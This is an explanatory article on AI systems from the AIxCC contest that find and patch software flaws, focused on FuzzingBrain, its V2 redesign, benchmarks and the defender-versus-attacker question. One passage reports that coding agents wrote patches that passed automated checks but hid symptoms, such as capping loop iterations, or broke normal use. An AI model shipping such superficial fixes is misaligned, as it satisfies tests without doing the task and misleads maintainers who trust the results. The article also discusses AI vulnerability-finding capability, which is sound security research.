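A bad patch can pass even a working check. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 63 seeded flaws with two general patching agents, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and a minimal agent from Team Atlanta's system that searches the code and writes a patch. Each agent received a POV, the sanitizer's report and the list of active function calls, and had three runs per flaw. Claude Code produced 53 patches that built, stopped the POV and passed the project's tests, and the minimal agent produced 57. Two security experts reviewed these patches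 and rejected 20 of Claude Code's (37.7%) and 26 of the minimal agent's (45.6%).

One rejected patch was for Commons Compress, a Java library that handles archive files. An archive can contain symbolic links, which point to other files. The flaw allowed a link to point outside the folder where the user was unpacking the archive. A correct patch checks where each link leads and refuses any that point outside the folder. The rejected patch instead rewrote relative links as absolute paths. A harmless link from "latest" to "version2" in the same folder would become a link to the full path of "version2" on that computer, and would break if the user moved the folder. The patch passed the project's tests because they didn't cover this case.

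Other patches hid the symptom instead of fixing the faulty logic. For example, when a flaw caused an infinite loop, agents often just capped the number of iterations. The contest's rules discouraged patches that hide a problem, such as preventing memory from being freed twice by deleting every call that frees memory, but subtle cases are hard to detect automatically.

A later benchmark by Shen and colleagues, summarised in Vaughan's *PatchBench* (2026), found that checking only whether the crash had stopped inflated agents' success rates 1.83-fold on average. The minimal agent's count was inflated by almost the same factor, even though its patches had also passed the projects' tests. Of its 57 accepted patches, 31 survived review.

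Zhang and colleagues compare these rejection rates with the 16% to 21% of patches that the organisers marked inaccurate for Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, and conclude that the best contest systems wrote sounder patches. The comparison is weak because the organisers' figure includes surplus patches that worked and can leave out patches with errors that only a human reviewer would notice.

FuzzingBrain's 14 accurate patches had to stop the POVs of all seven teams, which was a tougher automatic test than the agents' patches faced. If experts rejected them at the same rate as the agents' patches, five or six of the 14 would be wrong. The true number is probably lower because rivals' POVs would have exposed some incomplete fixes. But those POVs could not have caught an error like the one in Commons Compress, where the patch stopped the attack but damaged ordinary use.

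## The open-source release, the later versions and the debate on AI cyber capability

After the final, all seven teams released their systems as open source. Four were ready on the day of the results, and AIxCC scheduled FuzzingBrain's release for two days later, 10 August 2025. Sheng and colleagues put three versions on GitHub: the exact system that ran in the final, its predecessor from the semifinal, and a smaller version that runs on one machine. The licence is probably MIT, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. AIxCC included an MIT licence file as an appendix to the June version of its rules, and its *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide Version 1* (2025) has a section on the licence file in each team's repository.

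### Running the released code

According to FuzzingBrain's *Quickstart*, a user needs Linux, the container software Docker, the Go programming language and a paid account with at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. One command with the address of a code repository starts a full scan, and adding two commits to the command starts a delta scan instead. The project under test also needs a working OSS-Fuzz set-up, since FuzzingBrain relies on its build scripts and harnesses.

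The full contest version is much harder to use. Zhang and colleagues point out that the finalists ran on their own cloud clusters with hundreds of dollars to spend per challenge, while a small open-source project needs something cheap that works on a single computer. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that all seven systems remained largely unusable outside their original teams because each depended on contest cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. Their remedy is a shared framework for running such systems, now hosted by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. FuzzingBrain's single-machine version does not need the contest's cloud, but someone still has to maintain it as models and build tools change. In slides for a 2026 community event (OpenSSF's *OSS-CRS*, 2026), the foundation described the contest systems as largely unmaintained.

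Sheng and colleagues also adapted the system to compare language models. Their FuzzingBrain Leaderboard uses 36 challenges from the practice rounds, 16 in C and 20 in Java. Each model works alone and has one hour to find and patch each flaw, starting with the right harness and a finished static analysis. POVs and patches earn the same points as in the contest, without deductions for lateness or errors.

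In the team's early results on 19 delta scans, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 would each have earned 150 of 152 possible points under the leaderboard's scoring, and GPT-4o would have earned 66. In FuzzingBrain's *Filling a Critical Gap*, the team planned monthly updates with new models, but these challenges cannot distinguish between later models because four models from 2025 had already nearly completed them. The team has since built a harder benchmark.

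### FuzzingBrain V2

In May 2026, the team published FuzzingBrain V2, a redesign of the part that finds vulnerabilities. V2 does not write patches, and the team leaves that for future work.

V2 replaces the original's independent scripts with a chain of agents, which are language models that can search the code, run tests and use the results to choose their next step. The first agent divides the code that a harness can reach into at most five features, such as reading captions or decoding pixels. A second agent then examines the functions one at a time, because models given several at once tend to overlook some.

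When this agent finds a possible flaw, it records a "suspicious point". For the caption bug, the entry might read: "The caption reader copies the number of bytes given by the length byte without checking that number against the buffer size." The entry also names the function and the type of fault. Sheng and colleagues avoid line numbers because models often get them wrong. They also argue that a single line gives a model too little context to judge a flaw, while a whole function is too much to examine closely.

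A third agent checks whether an input could reach the suspicious code and whether the existing safeguards work. It rejects the code as a candidate only when it is certain, since missing a flaw is worse than failing to trigger a crash. A fourth agent writes scripts that generate inputs, several variants at a time. After 15 failed attempts, it can trace which functions the program ran and find where an input left the path to the suspicious code.

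Two kinds of fuzzing run alongside the agents. A background fuzzer explores everything the harness can reach, starting from files that a model wrote for each feature and for the rejected suspicious points. A targeted fuzzer works on one suspicious point at a time, varying the fourth agent's failed inputs while that agent prepares its next attempt.

### The test on the contest's C flaws

The team ran V2 on the 40 seeded C flaws from the final and compared it with the contest systems and with Claude Code. The table also includes the plain fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues ran on the same flaws.

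| System | Flaws found | Models | Right harness supplied | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain V2 | 36 | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5 | Yes | None |
| Plain fuzzer | 30 | None | Yes | None |
| Team Atlanta | 29 | Available by June 2025 | No | None |
| Claude Code | 26 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Up to 2 hours per challenge |
| Original FuzzingBrain | 14 | Available by June 2025 | No | None |

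The rise from 14 to 36 greatly overstates the improvement in design. V2 had newer models and was given the right harness and sanitizer for each flaw, while the original had to search many harnesses at once and stopped submitting partway through the final. Other contest systems also crashed or failed to build some projects. V2's designers already knew about these flaws, which were new to the contest systems.

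Claude Code is a fairer comparison because it used a model of the same generation and had the same information about the harness. V2 found ten more flaws, although a person guided Claude Code. But V2 could spend up to four hours on a full scan, twice as long as Claude Code.

The plain fuzzer is the most awkward comparison for V2 because it found only six fewer flaws without any AI, though it could run for up to six hours on each harness. V2 was usually much faster. Its successful delta scans averaged 12 minutes and $19, and its successful full scans averaged 18 minutes and $35. The whole test cost $1,785.60. V2 spent $119 to $379 on each of the four flaws it missed.

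V2's main advantage was on flaws that random changes to a file are very unlikely to trigger. It found the two curl flaws that every contest system had missed, taking 67 minutes for one and 100 for the other. One flaw of this type required an agent to work out an encryption scheme from the source code and reproduce it exactly across a multi-step exchange.

The team then removed one part of V2 at a time:

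| Version | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 36 |
| No background fuzzer | 35 |
| No checking of suspicious points | 30 |
| No division into features | 29 |
| No execution feedback | 28 |
| No targeted fuzzer | 19 |

The background fuzzer was the first to trigger 21 of the 36 flaws in the full test, many of them within minutes. Without it, the targeted search still found nearly all of these 21 but took longer. Execution feedback mattered most for the 12 flaws that the team classed as hard. V2 found nine of them with feedback and only one without it, because the agents could no longer tell whether their inputs had reached the right code.

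### New flaws and faulty harnesses

The team also ran V2 on real projects, with a budget of about $200 each. The paper's abstract reports 29 zero-days in 12 projects, all confirmed and fixed, but its results table lists 41 in 19 projects. According to the table, maintainers had confirmed 26 of these, in 12 projects, and fixed 23. The abstract's 12 projects are therefore the ones with confirmed flaws, but its figure of 29 matches none of the table's totals. The table is the better source because its figures for each project add up to its totals.

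A crash in such a search can also come from a mistake in the harness. If the harness for the image library does not initialise the library before loading a picture, the program may crash on a valid file. The sanitizer's report looks genuine, and the maintainer loses time finding out that the library did not cause the crash. In earlier work on automatic harness writing, up to 94% of crash reports were false.

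*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents QuartetFuzz, a system that writes harnesses and checks them before fuzzing starts. A harness must contain no bugs of its own, call the library's functions in a valid order, go through the public interface, and test code that an attacker could plausibly reach. An agent reads the finished harness, picks the rules the harness seems most likely to break, and writes inputs to expose any violations.

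The team sent 42 bug reports from QuartetFuzz to 23 projects. Maintainers confirmed or fixed 29, rejected two and had given no verdict on the other 11. The team reports a false-positive rate of 4.8%, which could still rise if maintainers reject more of the reports. QuartetFuzz also found 53 faults in 586 existing harnesses, and maintainers have fixed 35. Repairing one harness exposed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that was more than 25 years old.

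FuzzingBrain's website, *LLM-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patching*, lists 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, 43 of them confirmed and 36 fixed. V2's 41 flaws and QuartetFuzz's 42 reports add up to 83, more than the website's total, so some flaws probably appear in both papers.

### A benchmark without fixed targets

*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, August 2026) uses many of these flaws as test material. The benchmark has 77 challenges from 43 open-source projects. A model receives the source code and a harness, and has 30 minutes and 100 turns to cause as many different crashes as it can. Other benchmarks usually require the model to trigger one particular flaw, so they give no credit for a different real bug.

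The score for each challenge is the number of distinct crashes, up to three, multiplied by a difficulty weight from 1 to 5. Crashes count as distinct if they differ in fault type or in the functions involved, so one bug can sometimes count more than once.

| Model | Challenges with a crash | Score out of 579 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60 | 196 | $193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 156 | $253 |
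| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 58 | $43 |

The scores are less informative than the counts of challenges. The team set the weights from the results of these same three models and admits that this is circular. It automatically gave the highest weight to the 13 challenges that no model crashed. These make up 195 of the 579 points, so none of the three could have scored above 384. Reaching the maximum would also require three distinct crashes in every challenge, although each was built around one known bug. Opus 4.8 often stopped early, using a median of 51 turns, so its result probably understates what it can do. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than these three, and the 13 unsolved challenges do not establish a limit on AI.

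### Does the ability come from the model?

At DEF CON in 2025, Sheng and colleagues argued that language models were already very good at finding and patching vulnerabilities, and that the hard part was building a reliable system around them. Their model comparison supports the first claim. With the same system and 19 tasks, GPT-4o produced 7 working patches, while four other models produced 19.

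OpenSSF's later *CRSBench Results* shows the model's effect even more clearly. It compared five combinations of coding agent and model, using the same prompts and 51 flaws from the AIxCC final. Claude Code found 47 flaws and repaired 42 of them with Claude Opus 4.6, but found only 23 and repaired 16 with the smaller Haiku 4.5. The agent software and prompts were the same, so the model must account for most of the difference.

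On a larger set of 304 flaws, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and basic instructions found 244. A fuzzer alone found 80, only six of which the agent missed. By then, a general coding agent could do most of what the finalists had built elaborate systems to do.

Zhang and colleagues put more weight on the system. They conclude that reliability and accuracy decided the contest, and that a system that reliably applied ordinary fuzzing and simple patching would have finished in the top three. V2's results also support this view, since it found ten more flaws than Claude Code with models of the same generation.

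That advantage may not have lasted. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 found 92% of the 51 flaws in OpenSSF's test, about the same as V2's 90% on the C flaws. The tests differ in important ways, since OpenSSF's included Java, allowed up to eight hours and counted a flaw as found if any of three attempts succeeded. Still, a newer model with simple instructions seems to have provided much of the benefit of V2's specialised agents. Neither test required a system to run unattended for six days across dozens of projects, the task on which most contest systems failed. The model now seems to matter more for finding a given flaw, but doing so reliably at scale still depends on engineering.

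### Defenders and attackers

DARPA designed AIxCC on the view that these tools can help defenders, and weighted the scoring towards patches. The best evidence for this view is the flaws that have already been fixed, including the 23 zero-days from V2 and the old flaw in OpenSSL. The work was also fairly cheap, as AIxCC put the average cost of a successful result in the final at about $152. Defenders can also scan a change before they release it, when attackers may not yet have seen the code.

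But an attacker can use a flaw without repairing it, while a defender has to write a correct patch, get the maintainers to accept it and wait for users to install it. The seven systems in the final found 25 zero-days but patched only 12 of them. When the team published V2's results, 18 of the 41 flaws it had found remained unfixed, including all five in BlueZ, the Bluetooth software for Linux. Finding flaws faster also does little good if nobody reads the reports. The team offered its help to 50 projects, and 58% never replied. Those that did reply worried most about a flood of false reports like those from earlier tools.

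These figures do not measure how useful the tools are to attackers. Turning a crash into control of a computer takes further work, which the contest did not test. The gap between finding and repairing flaws has also narrowed. In OpenSSF's test, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 repaired 89% of the flaws it found. When OpenSSF supplied the flaws to three leading coding agents, each repaired 86% to 87% across all attempts. The success rate fell to 75% to 81% for long patches and for flaws whose cause was far from the crash.

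OpenSSF checked these patches automatically, using the projects' own tests and extra POVs. Experts had rejected many of an older model's patches even though they passed similar checks, so the true success rate may be considerably lower. For now, the tools favour defenders mainly where someone can act on a report quickly, because an attacker with the same tool has much more time in a project where nobody responds. The maintainers of the printing system CUPS fixed all six flaws that V2 found there.

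### Open release

In AIxCC's *Open Source Archive*, the organisers say they released all seven systems to speed up the use of the technology in software development and security. The release has helped research. Zhang and colleagues used the code to check how each system really worked, and Chin and colleagues built a framework so that others could use the systems. FuzzingBrain V2 extends the original FuzzingBrain.

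Although attackers can also download FuzzingBrain's code, it probably gives them little that they could not get elsewhere, since a general coding agent with basic instructions now finds most of the flaws in OpenSSF's benchmark. Maintainers have also benefited only modestly because the systems are hard to run, but the harm from publishing this code is probably smaller still.

Access to capable models matters more. FuzzingBrain depended on commercial models, whose providers can refuse service to a suspected attacker. Before the final, the team tried the open models Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, but the results did not justify a switch. In one test of locating 14 flaws in the web server NGINX, the best open model found eight, while Google's inexpensive Gemini 2.0 Flash found 11. In OpenSSF's later test, the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.1 found 43 of the 51 contest flaws, four fewer than Opus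 4.6, at about a fifth of the cost. Anyone can run such a model on their own hardware, without depending on a provider that could refuse them service.
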